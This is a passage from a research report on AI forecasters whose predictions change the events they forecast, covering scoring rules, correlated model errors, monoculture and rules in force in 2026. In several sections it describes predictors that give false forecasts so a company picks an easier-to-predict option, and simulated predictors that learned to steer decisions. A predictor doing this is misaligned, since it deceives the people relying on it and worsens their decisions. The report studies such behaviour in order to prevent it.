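The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can check without human help. Checking whether a medical treatment works, for example, requires somebody to give the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. People also cannot respond to a hidden answer by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best forecast would then have to include the effect of the second oracle's answer.

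A later design, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), hides answers only within the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Developers then don't have to withhold real answers, but the system must plan as the design specifies. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle blind to its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to train one reliably.

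### Forecasts that state what people will do

A predictor can instead give a separate forecast for each possible response. Suppose that officials will impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can be correct, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But a predictor can correctly forecast a large outbreak without distancing and none with it.

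*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when this succeeds. The forecast must be conditional on something that, once people know it, leaves the forecast with no further effect on the outcome. If a designer knows only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is certain to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

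This requirement is hard to meet. If an outbreak forecast also leads people to stay at home without orders, it can still change the outcome even when it is conditional on official policy. In the bank run, the forecast affects the outcome by prompting withdrawals, which are themselves the run. A forecast of what will happen if most depositors withdraw would be correct but almost useless.

Even when the condition separates the two, accuracy can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which can be told as a choice between two advertising campaigns. Campaign A has a 50% chance of success and campaign B has 25%. The company will run whichever has the higher forecast and score the predictor only on that one. If the predictor is honest, the company runs A and the predictor's quadratic score averages 0.50. If it falsely gives A a 20%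 chance, the company runs B. The predictor's forecast for B is correct, and B is easier to predict, so its average score rises to 0.625. The company's chance of success has halved, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual proper scoring rules cannot prevent this in general. For any such rule, people could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast score best. In some cases, the false forecast can even be about the action that people then take. They propose two solutions.

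The designer can reward the predictor mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose a successful campaign earns the predictor 1 point, a failed one earns 0, and the accuracy bonus is at most 0.2. An honest predictor can expect at least 0.5, and one that steers the company to B can expect at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the actions, so the designer needs a rough estimate of that difference. The designer also has to define a good outcome, and the company has to choose its actions by the same definition.

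The other solution is to score only the error and leave out the uncertainty. This removes the reward for making events predictable, but it requires several outcomes under the same forecast, because a single outcome, such as one election, cannot show how far a probability was from the truth. If a hundred banks like the newspaper's each had a forecast of 100%, about 95 would have runs, and the average penalty, after a correction for chance, would be about 0.003. Honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an average penalty of zero, so they would beat the false alarm but still tie with one another.

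### Making predictors compete

Hudson solves the campaign problem by asking two predictors and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. For each campaign, the company uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. Suppose A's true chance is 50%, and one predictor reports that while the other falsely reports 20%. The company runs A. The first predictor's accuracy score averages 0.50 and the second's 0.32, so their final scores are +0.18 and −0.18. If both had reported 20%, the company would have run B and both would have scored zero, but either could have gained 0.18 by reporting 50% for A instead.

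A predictor gains nothing by steering the company to an easier question, because the question becomes easier for its rival too. Hudson proves that when neither predictor can gain by changing its forecasts, the company takes its best action and has honest forecasts for it, though forecasts about the other actions may still be somewhat wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this result, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

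The proof assumes that the predictors know the same true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a predictor could influence what the professor orders by forecasting a poor meal. The method also suits a single decision-maker who can choose among actions better than it suits a newspaper whose readers each decide for themselves.

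Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the predictors learn from their influence on the decision. Without competition, they became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the decision-maker took but worse across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When the predictors competed under zero-sum scoring, both their accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

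A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different predictions from the same model removed this behaviour faster and more fully than training that ignored the forecast's influence. When the competing predictions were identical, the advantage disappeared. Hudson suspects that different predictions helped because they led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions.

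### Evidence from current models

No one seems to have published a test of any of these remedies on a current language model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had a single hidden layer of 128 units, Hudson used a toy environment, and Boeken and colleagues used synthetic data. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists performativity among the fundamental problems with AI oracles.

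Turtel and colleagues' work suggests that a test would be practical. Researchers could train a language model the same way, but on simulated events in which readers act on its forecasts. They would know the response function, so they could measure whether the forecasts moved towards a fixed point or towards the false answer with the highest score.

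## What changes when many decision-makers consult the same AI predictors?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions, so people have more reason to act on AI forecasts than they used to.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 their lead over the ten best bots was only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The strongest humans may still have a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

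ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked mostly alone that year, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

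Market prices are harder to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the results of 527 forecasters and found none that had clearly done better than the price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone, so its forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

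AI systems seem to be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would affect crime if adopted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these questions about a year ago. It also cites experts who thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

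### Who uses them?

Traders are the best-documented users. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one start-up founder says the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another founder says their company's AI is beating the stock market by 25%. Both claims come from the founders themselves, and luck may explain part of the results.

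Other people can now afford forecasts too. In the same article, one company's AI gave a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

It is much less clear how many important decisions depend on AI forecasts. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a report that 37% of UK government departments were actively using AI, but that figure covers every use, including drafting documents.

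### A forecast nobody published

A poll or a credit rating is a single public figure, so critics can check it and researchers can look for its effects, but an AI predictor gives its answers privately. Suppose ten thousand customers of one bank consult the same AI in the same week, some asking whether the bank is likely to fail, others whether to move their savings or which bank is safest. If the AI slightly overestimates the risk that the bank will fail, thousands of them may withdraw money, although nobody has published a forecast of a run.

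The depositors cannot see how many others received the same advice, and neither can the bank or its regulator. The AI company could look in its own records, but it would have to recognise that differently worded questions concerned the same event, and it would not have its rivals' records. Researchers could study the Fed's announcements, but they have no equivalent here because the AI's answers are private and arrive at all hours.

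When many decision-makers consult the same AI predictor, it is harder to find a forecast that will still be correct after they react. A central bank knows that everyone can see its forecast, but an AI answering one depositor may be advising ten people or ten million, and the risk of a bank run depends on how many.

The AI can also tailor its answers. It might tell a customer whose savings exceed the deposit insurance limit to move some of the money, and tell a fully insured customer to do nothing. Both may be good advice, but the first could still cause a run if the bank has many large depositors. Because there is no longer a single p, the response function then depends on the whole pattern of answers.

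Some users may also let software agents act for them. An instruction to move savings whenever the forecast risk passes 5% works like a rating trigger. If many agents have the same default threshold, a small change in the forecast could lead them to move a lot of money within minutes, before anyone has considered whether the forecast is right.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Consulting different companies' models would reduce this common influence if their errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Pairwise correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was almost the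 same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and calls the models a single oracle with noise. But the measure also counts surprises as shared errors. If half of all events happen, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because both are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The comparison with humans is therefore fair only if errors were calculated the same way in the earlier research.

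Surprising outcomes cannot fully explain why the models' errors were correlated in Spiro's data. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error on these questions was 0.084, about half that of the models, so the models could have avoided much of their error. If the crowd's whole error was unavoidable and unrelated to the models' other mistakes, removing it leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' remaining errors. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the models shared many mistakes.

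Legal questions avoid the problem of surprise because the correct answers already exist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often produced a wrong answer anyway.

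Two teams asked newer models to forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before each was played. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, found that four leading assistants picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDCUP ARENA*, found that six models all agreed in 76% of matches. Those six models were right 63.9% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model.

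Much of this agreement came from following the betting market. In Ding and colleagues' data, each assistant's probabilities correlated at 0.97 or higher with those implied by the odds. Following the odds is sensible when they are accurate. But if traders also rely on AI forecasts, the AI may treat a price as independent evidence when its own earlier answers helped to set it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Fed's decisions about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

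### Have AI errors spread to people?

Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters had started to copy the models. Spiro took 179 questions that opened before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and stayed open well into 2023, and compared the crowd's forecast on each just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the figures the models later gave, but it had also moved towards the truth, as it would if people were just learning from the news.

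After allowing for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd's forecast moved by 0.23 percentage points for every 10-point gap between its earlier forecast and the models' figure. This was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36), but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

The crowd was also much more accurate than these models, so it had little reason to defer to them, and the comparison covers only the first few months of ChatGPT. The result is therefore weak evidence about a small business that consults a much better AI today.

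Spiro also compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT's launch, with a correlation of 0.87, and did not become more similar afterwards. Perhaps the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison used only five topics, so this is weak evidence, but decision-makers who don't consult AI may still share human errors rather than judge independently.

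### What is a second opinion worth?

Suppose several models are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ. If someone averages n of their forecasts, the share of a single model's error variance that remains is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 67% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 55% | 79% |
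| Unlimited | 20% | 50% | 77% |

When models' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging even an unlimited number of models removes less than a quarter of the error variance. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.2 would remove more than half. Part of the 0.77 comes from events that no model could have predicted, but the calculation still shows that agreement between models provides little reassurance.

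The gain from averaging can also be calculated from the forecasts themselves. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the squared error of an average forecast exactly equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. When a second company's AI answered the question about colds, it gave 8.8%, close to the first company's 7%. Each figure is 0.9 points from their average, so averaging reduces the squared error by only 0.009², or less than 0.0001. The second forecast may make a reader much more confident while adding almost no accuracy.

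Choosing models that differ helps more than asking many of them. Aitchison and colleagues tried every permitted way to divide five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone, but removing it from the best combination reduced accuracy the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. Users may have few models that differ much to choose from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found only modest diversity among models from 20 providers.

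### When a better tool leads to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People often compare it to planting one crop everywhere, which works until a disease arrives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

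In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or a shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. A firm's own judgement ranks the good one first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good one first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

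| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

A firm has a better chance of hiring the good candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, slightly less than the 40.6% it would have had if neither had adopted it. The chance is lower because both firms miss the good candidate when the algorithm does, whereas if they judged independently, one might succeed where the other failed.

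Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen in a broad class of ranking models. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though they would be better off if neither did. The harm depends on the algorithm being only moderately better, and in the example it disappears once the algorithm ranks the good candidate first more than 62.5% of the time.

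Later work also suggests that the danger has limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere, but finds the argument about lost information more compelling.

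In hiring, firms gain by choosing differently from one another, as drivers do when they look for an empty road. AI systems may be bad at differing in this way. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people made more varied choices when a game rewarded them for it, while language models' choices remained as similar as before.

### Measuring a predictor's influence

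*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. For each change the company could make to the algorithm, the method compares what each person would do with and without the change, then averages the differences. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service. Its power is how much it could alter traffic by changing its published predictions.

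Researchers can set a minimum for a company's performative power by testing any single change to its predictions. If raising the stated risk of a bank run from 10% to 20% makes users withdraw an extra 3% of their deposits on average, the company's power, measured by the share of deposits withdrawn, is at least 3 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little accuracy by influencing events instead of just learning from past data.

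A company could measure its power to change what users do by giving randomly chosen users slightly higher or lower answers to the same question, then comparing how they acted. It may not need to add the variation itself, because Alur and colleagues found that separate runs of an AI forecaster often disagree.

In a bank run, though, comparing individuals would miss part of the effect, because one depositor's withdrawal can frighten another who never consulted the AI. Comparing whole towns or banks would capture more of it, but deliberately giving one town more alarming forecasts would be hard to justify.

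In Hardt and colleagues' model, personalisation increases a company's power and competition reduces it. Two companies offering perfect substitutes can have no power, because people would switch rather than adapt to either. Competition may do less to limit the power of AI predictors, because rival predictors may give the same answer.

For example, the event in the first section has a 20% chance if nobody heeds the forecast, and a 20% chance plus 0.6 times the published figure if everyone does. Suppose three companies each reach a fifth of the audience and publish the same forecast, p, while the remaining two-fifths ignore forecasts. The true probability is then 0.2 + 0.36p, and the correct forecast is about 31%. If each company allows only for its own readers' reactions, it will calculate 0.2 + 0.12p and forecast about 23%. The true probability will then be about 28%, so all three forecasts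 will be about five points too low, even though each company measured its own influence correctly.

### What have financial authorities found?

Financial authorities have mostly warned about shared AI models and have little evidence yet of harm. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said firms using similar models and data could take similar positions without realising it, and then make a crisis worse by reacting in the same way. The Financial Stability Board had raised the same concern in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data.

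The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that investment funds using AI traded much more often than other actively managed funds, and that some traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which might be a sign of herding. But other investors were also selling heavily that month, and these funds did not depend on today's language models.

Economic models give different results for the effect. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which the risk to the financial system rises faster than the share of investors using AI. In the paper's own model, the effect of AI changes direction depending on market conditions. Both could be right, because Meng and Chen measure the danger of extreme losses and the paper measures average outcomes.

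### Could shared forecasts reduce herding?

People often herd because they have poor information and assume that others know more. A good private forecast could give them a reason to stop. Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested this in 2025 by having language models play a trading game. Each player receives private information, sees what earlier players did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their private information than human players had, and herded less. But they could still herd when explicitly told to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

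Each model in that game had its own information, but in a real market, many investors' AIs may read the same news and draw the same conclusion. Their trades could then be similar even if none of them copies another.

AI advice doesn't necessarily make people's forecasts more alike. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2024 experiment in which language-model assistants improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23% without reducing the diversity of their forecasts. But the participants were making their own forecasts, and someone who just wants a quick answer may copy the AI's.

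Whether copying does harm depends on how independent people's errors were before. Suppose a thousand lenders estimate a bank's losses. Each lender's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, so their average estimate has an error variance of about 0.2. Now they all switch to the same AI forecast, which has an error variance of 0.5. Each lender's error variance is halved, but that of the average is two and a half times as large, because the lenders all make the same error and averaging can't reduce it. If their original errors had a correlation of 0.6, switching would improve the average too, cutting its error variance from about 0.6 to 0.5.

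The average matters most when everyone's actions add up, as in a bank run or a market price. When each decision affects only the person making it, a more accurate shared forecast usually helps. Many cases fall in between. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) points out that spreading farms across several models doesn't make any one farm's advice more accurate, but it can reduce the damage from errors that many farms share.

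Prices can also correct a shared mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers. The agents crowded onto the same carriers on the first day, but how long the crowding lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. A crowded carrier can raise its price, which gives the agents a reason to choose another. A bank that is losing deposits may not have time to adjust in a similar way.

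## Which institutional practices would carry over to AI predictors?

Central banks, pollsters, rating agencies and epidemic modellers have ways of limiting the harm their forecasts can do, but each method depends on a feature of the institution that uses it. For example, the Fed can release its projections to everyone at once because nobody else publishes them.

| Practice | What it depends on | Does an AI predictor meet the condition? | Verdict |
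|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional projections and scenarios | The condition covers whatever people do in response | Yes for one decision-maker's choice, no for a crowd whose reaction is the outcome | Carries over for decisions |
| Scheduled release to everyone at once | One publisher, one figure and an audience that can wait | No, answers are private and immediate | Needs changing |
| Blackouts | Few publishers, all within reach of one law | No | Fails |
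| Quarantine | Few people see the data early | Yes, if the company limits who sees users' questions | Carries over |
| Advance notice to the party concerned | One announcement and time to check it | Only for forecasts it publishes | Needs changing |
| Outlooks and watch lists | Contracts ignore the warning | No, software can act on any warning | Fails |
| Removing hard-wired reliance | Someone has authority over the rules | Yes | Carries over |
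| Disclosure of methods | Experts can check a stable method | Partly | Needs changing |
| Evaluation after the event | A full record of forecasts | Only if the developer keeps one | Needs changing |
| Refusal to forecast | Nobody else can supply the forecast, and silence reveals nothing | Rarely | Needs changing |

### Attaching conditions

An AI predictor could use conditional projections to help a minister compare two vaccination policies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend building forecasts around such choices. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives decision-makers little idea of whether their actions would change it. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, would use wording such as "if no action is taken" and show several scenarios side by side, so that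 a gloomy forecast doesn't persuade people that effort is pointless.

A chatbot can repeat the condition attached to its forecast every time someone asks, whereas newspapers often drop an epidemic modeller's condition from the headline. The chatbot's condition can still get lost if another program extracts the number and passes it on alone, so developers would have to send the number and condition together.

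Conditional forecasts work for the minister because the forecast affects the outcome only through the minister's choice. They do little in a bank run, where the depositors' reaction to the forecast is the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention that some Covid-19 forecasters instead looked only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect on the figures. Depositors can move money within minutes, so any period short enough to avoid their reaction would be too short for a useful forecast.

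Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because a predictor could have an excellent record and still be wrong about every option ministers rejected.

### Timing and warnings

An AI company could adopt part of the practice of scheduled releases by giving every user the same forecast on a sensitive question and updating it only at set times. Nobody would gain by asking an hour before everyone else, and researchers could measure reactions in the half hour after each update, as they do with Fed announcements. But the forecast would sometimes be out of date, and users could get around the schedule by asking a rival's AI, or by asking whether to move their savings instead of whether their bank will fail.

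Blackouts are even less likely to work. France already cannot stop Belgian and Swiss media from publishing election figures, and anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model at home. Holding back actual results is more practical because few organisations have them. For elections in the United States and Brazil, for example, ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press only after polls close, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

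AI companies could also use quarantine to protect information about what users ask, a use broadcasters didn't need. A sudden rise in questions about one bank would be valuable to a trader, so an AI company should limit which employees can see such patterns and forbid them to trade on what they learn.

Advance notice works for S&P because it has one decision to show a government and can wait a day for corrections. An AI company cannot send a bank thousands of differently worded answers about it before users see them. The company could let the bank correct factual errors in the material the predictor relies on, though a bank in trouble might use this to delay bad news, as Enron did.

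AI predictors that give probabilities mostly don't need the outlooks that rating agencies publish. Agencies use outlooks to warn people between changes of grade, but a probability can already move in small steps, such as from 3% to 4%. A developer who replaced the probability with labels such as "low" and "elevated" to sound less alarming would create the kind of step that outlooks are supposed to soften. Companies could also program their software to act on the word "elevated" as easily as on a figure of 5%.

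### Reliance, checking and silence

Removing rules that act automatically on forecasts is the most promising practice, because nobody has to predict how people will react. Regulators can keep AI forecasts out of capital rules, companies can stop their software from moving money when a forecast crosses a fixed threshold, and developers can require a person to approve large transfers. This helps only if people use their own judgement, because an employee who approves whatever the AI recommends is no better than an automatic rule.

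Disclosure has to change more. An expert can often reproduce a poll's result from its sample, questions and weights, but nobody can reproduce a language model's forecast from a description of how the model works, and the developer may replace the model within months. Users would learn more from being told the model's version, its record on similar questions, and whether it used market prices or other AI forecasts.

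Sarma and colleagues also want independent checks of influential forecasting models, and forecasters who are independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI developer would lack that independence on questions about its own industry, such as whether a new AI law will pass.

Evaluating forecasts after the event requires a record of them. The Scenario Modeling Hub could score its projections because it had published them all, but most AI forecasts exist only in private conversations.

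Refusing to forecast works best when the forecaster knows something nobody else does. When Warsh declined to submit a dot, nobody else could report what he expected to vote for. But if one developer's AI refuses to forecast a bank's failure, users can ask another developer's.

### Keeping a log

The simplest further measure that software makes possible is to log every forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains when a log can and cannot show whether forecasts affected outcomes. Suppose a predictor always gives shaky banks a 10% risk of failure and sound ones 1%, and the shaky banks then lose more deposits. The forecast may have driven depositors away, or they may have left because the banks were shaky. If the same facts always lead to the same forecast, more data of the same kind will not separate the two causes.

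The log becomes useful when similar banks get different forecasts. This happens if the predictor's answers vary at random or if it rounds its figures, since rounding can put two nearly identical banks on opposite sides of a cut-off.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this using US census data on incomes, with simulated effects of forecasts added. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's characteristics and the logged forecasts. When the original predictor used a simple fixed formula, the second model failed once a new predictor replaced the original. When the original forecasts contained noise or rounding, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on outcomes under the new predictor. A little noise was enough, at least with 200,000 records. They still advise caution about using such results to judge a predictor very different from the original.

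Separate runs of a language model often give different answers to the same question, so developers' logs may already contain useful evidence if they record the question, answer, time and model version. Developers would find it harder to learn what users did next, because they rarely see users' bank accounts. Logs that included this information would need strong privacy protection.

### Withholding answers at random

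A developer could measure a predictor's influence more directly by withholding some answers. Suppose 20,000 people ask whether mortgage rates will rise, and the predictor gives no forecast to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 30% of those who get a forecast fix their rate within a month, compared with 24% of the rest, the forecast raised the share by 6 percentage points, give or take about 3. The true effect could be larger, because some of the 1,000 will have asked another AI.

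*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) discusses a test that replaces a predictor's yes-or-no forecasts with random ones, but nobody should issue random warnings of bank failures. Withholding forecasts is a gentler test because no one gets a false answer.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still see reasons not to randomise forecasts. Doing so can harm users and other people, and companies want to keep their services valuable. They give the example of a lender whose random credit forecasts would lead to random interest rates. Their method also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect another person's outcome, which is false in a bank run.

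### Telling users how many others have asked

The developer could also tell users how many of its other users have asked the same question, though it could not count people who asked elsewhere. This would help the drivers leaving the concert, who want to know how many others are taking the country road. It would be dangerous in a bank run, where depositors who saw a high number would have another reason to hurry. The developer would therefore have to know whether users gain by doing what others do or by doing something different.

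### What rules exist in 2026?

Brazil has gone furthest on elections. In March 2026, its electoral court (TSE) issued *Resolução nº 23.755*, which bans AI providers from ranking, recommending or favouring candidates, even when a user asks. It also bans new AI-made images, audio or video of candidates from 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours afterwards. The resolution does not mention forecasts. Listing candidates by their chance of winning is a kind of ranking, but the courts had not yet settled what counts as ranking when researchers tested the rule in May.

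Enforcement started slowly. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported in April that chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots in March, before the rule, and again in May, counting any ranking, whatever the criterion. The share of answers with a ranking rose from 66% to 78%, but all of that rise came from Meta AI, which went from 0% to 100% after Meta changed its model. The average for the other six fell from 77% to 74%, which could be chance because each chatbot was asked so few questions.

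The study also shows that voters can be given forecasts they didn't ask for. When researchers asked Perplexity who the best presidential candidate was, it quoted Polymarket odds that put Flávio Bolsonaro ahead of President Lula, alongside polls, most of which had Lula ahead. TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) sets out how internet companies must draw up plans for complying with the court's rules, and includes generative AI among the services covered.

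The large developers' election policies deal with voting information, political bias and misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule about forecasting who will win. OpenAI bans mass-produced campaign messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company tests whether its models search the web when people ask about polling or key races.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Google's default search still left out AI content on elections, although its Gemini chatbot answered such questions. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy. Bernard also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic count a refusal to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure bias. This may be a sensible measure of bias, but it discourages developers from using refusal to limit a forecast's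 influence.

AI companies' policies on financial uses mostly protect the person who receives the advice. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about finance and credit without human review. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved, but Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains that users can still ask financial questions. Anthropic requires human review and disclosure of AI use for some financial purposes, but only when consumers see the output, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). A forecasting tool that one business supplies to another's treasurer could therefore fall outside these requirements. None of these policies covers the effect of thousands of users following the same reasonable answer.

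The forecasting platform Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasters don't just copy it. It also discourages questions that would give people a reason to do something harmful. US law requires regulated exchanges to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate. These rules protect the forecast or discourage sabotage, but they don't require anyone to estimate how the forecast changes the event. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet separated the effect of prediction-market prices on elections from that of polls and news.

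General laws leave similar gaps:

- **Rumours about banks.** New York and Texas make it a crime to knowingly spread false statements about a bank's finances. An honest estimate of the risk is not a false statement.
- **Credit ratings.** The European Union's rules for rating agencies exempt private ratings that one customer orders for its own use. An AI's answer to one treasurer looks much like that.
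- **AI.** The EU's AI Act treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but this category does not cover forecasts about banks. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks to society as a whole, which might include bank runs, though the EU's code of practice does not name them among the risks that every such developer should assess.

No law seems to require an AI developer to measure or limit the effect of its forecasts on the events they concern.

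### Who would choose between fixed points?

When several forecasts would each come true if published, a central bank has a public mandate to choose among the outcomes, and legislators can question it about the results. Nobody has given an AI developer a goal for bank failures or elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a firm with enough influence over people may profit from steering them, so a developer's choice of forecast might also serve its own business.

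Some researchers would use a forecast's influence for good, while others would cancel it out by accounting for people's reactions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) cites the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither approach satisfactory because using the influence can damage the forecaster's credibility and cancelling it can waste a chance to do good.

A developer could adopt a neutral-looking rule, such as always choosing the fixed point closest to what would happen without a forecast. The newspaper's bank had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the risk of a run without a forecast were 15%, the predictor would publish 10%. The rule would usually keep the forecast's influence small, and outsiders could check whether the developer followed it. But if the risk without a forecast were 80%, the predictor would publish 90%, even though 10% would also have come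 true. Estimating what would happen without a forecast would also become harder once nearly everyone consults an AI.

Users cannot make the choice alone, because one depositor's choice affects all the others. A public body already responsible for the outcome would have a better claim to make it. For instance, a deposit insurer could set rules for how AI predictors answer questions about bank failures. But officials might prefer forecasts that hide their own mistakes, so they should at least have to publish the rules and let outsiders check how developers apply them.

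### Four thousand treasurers

Suppose 4,000 companies each keep $5 million at the same bank, far above the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. The bank can quickly raise $6 billion of the $20 billion it owes them, enough to repay 1,200 companies. If nobody consults an AI predictor, the bank has a 2% chance of failing this month. If it fails, each company that still has money there would lose $500,000, while moving the money beforehand costs $2,000.

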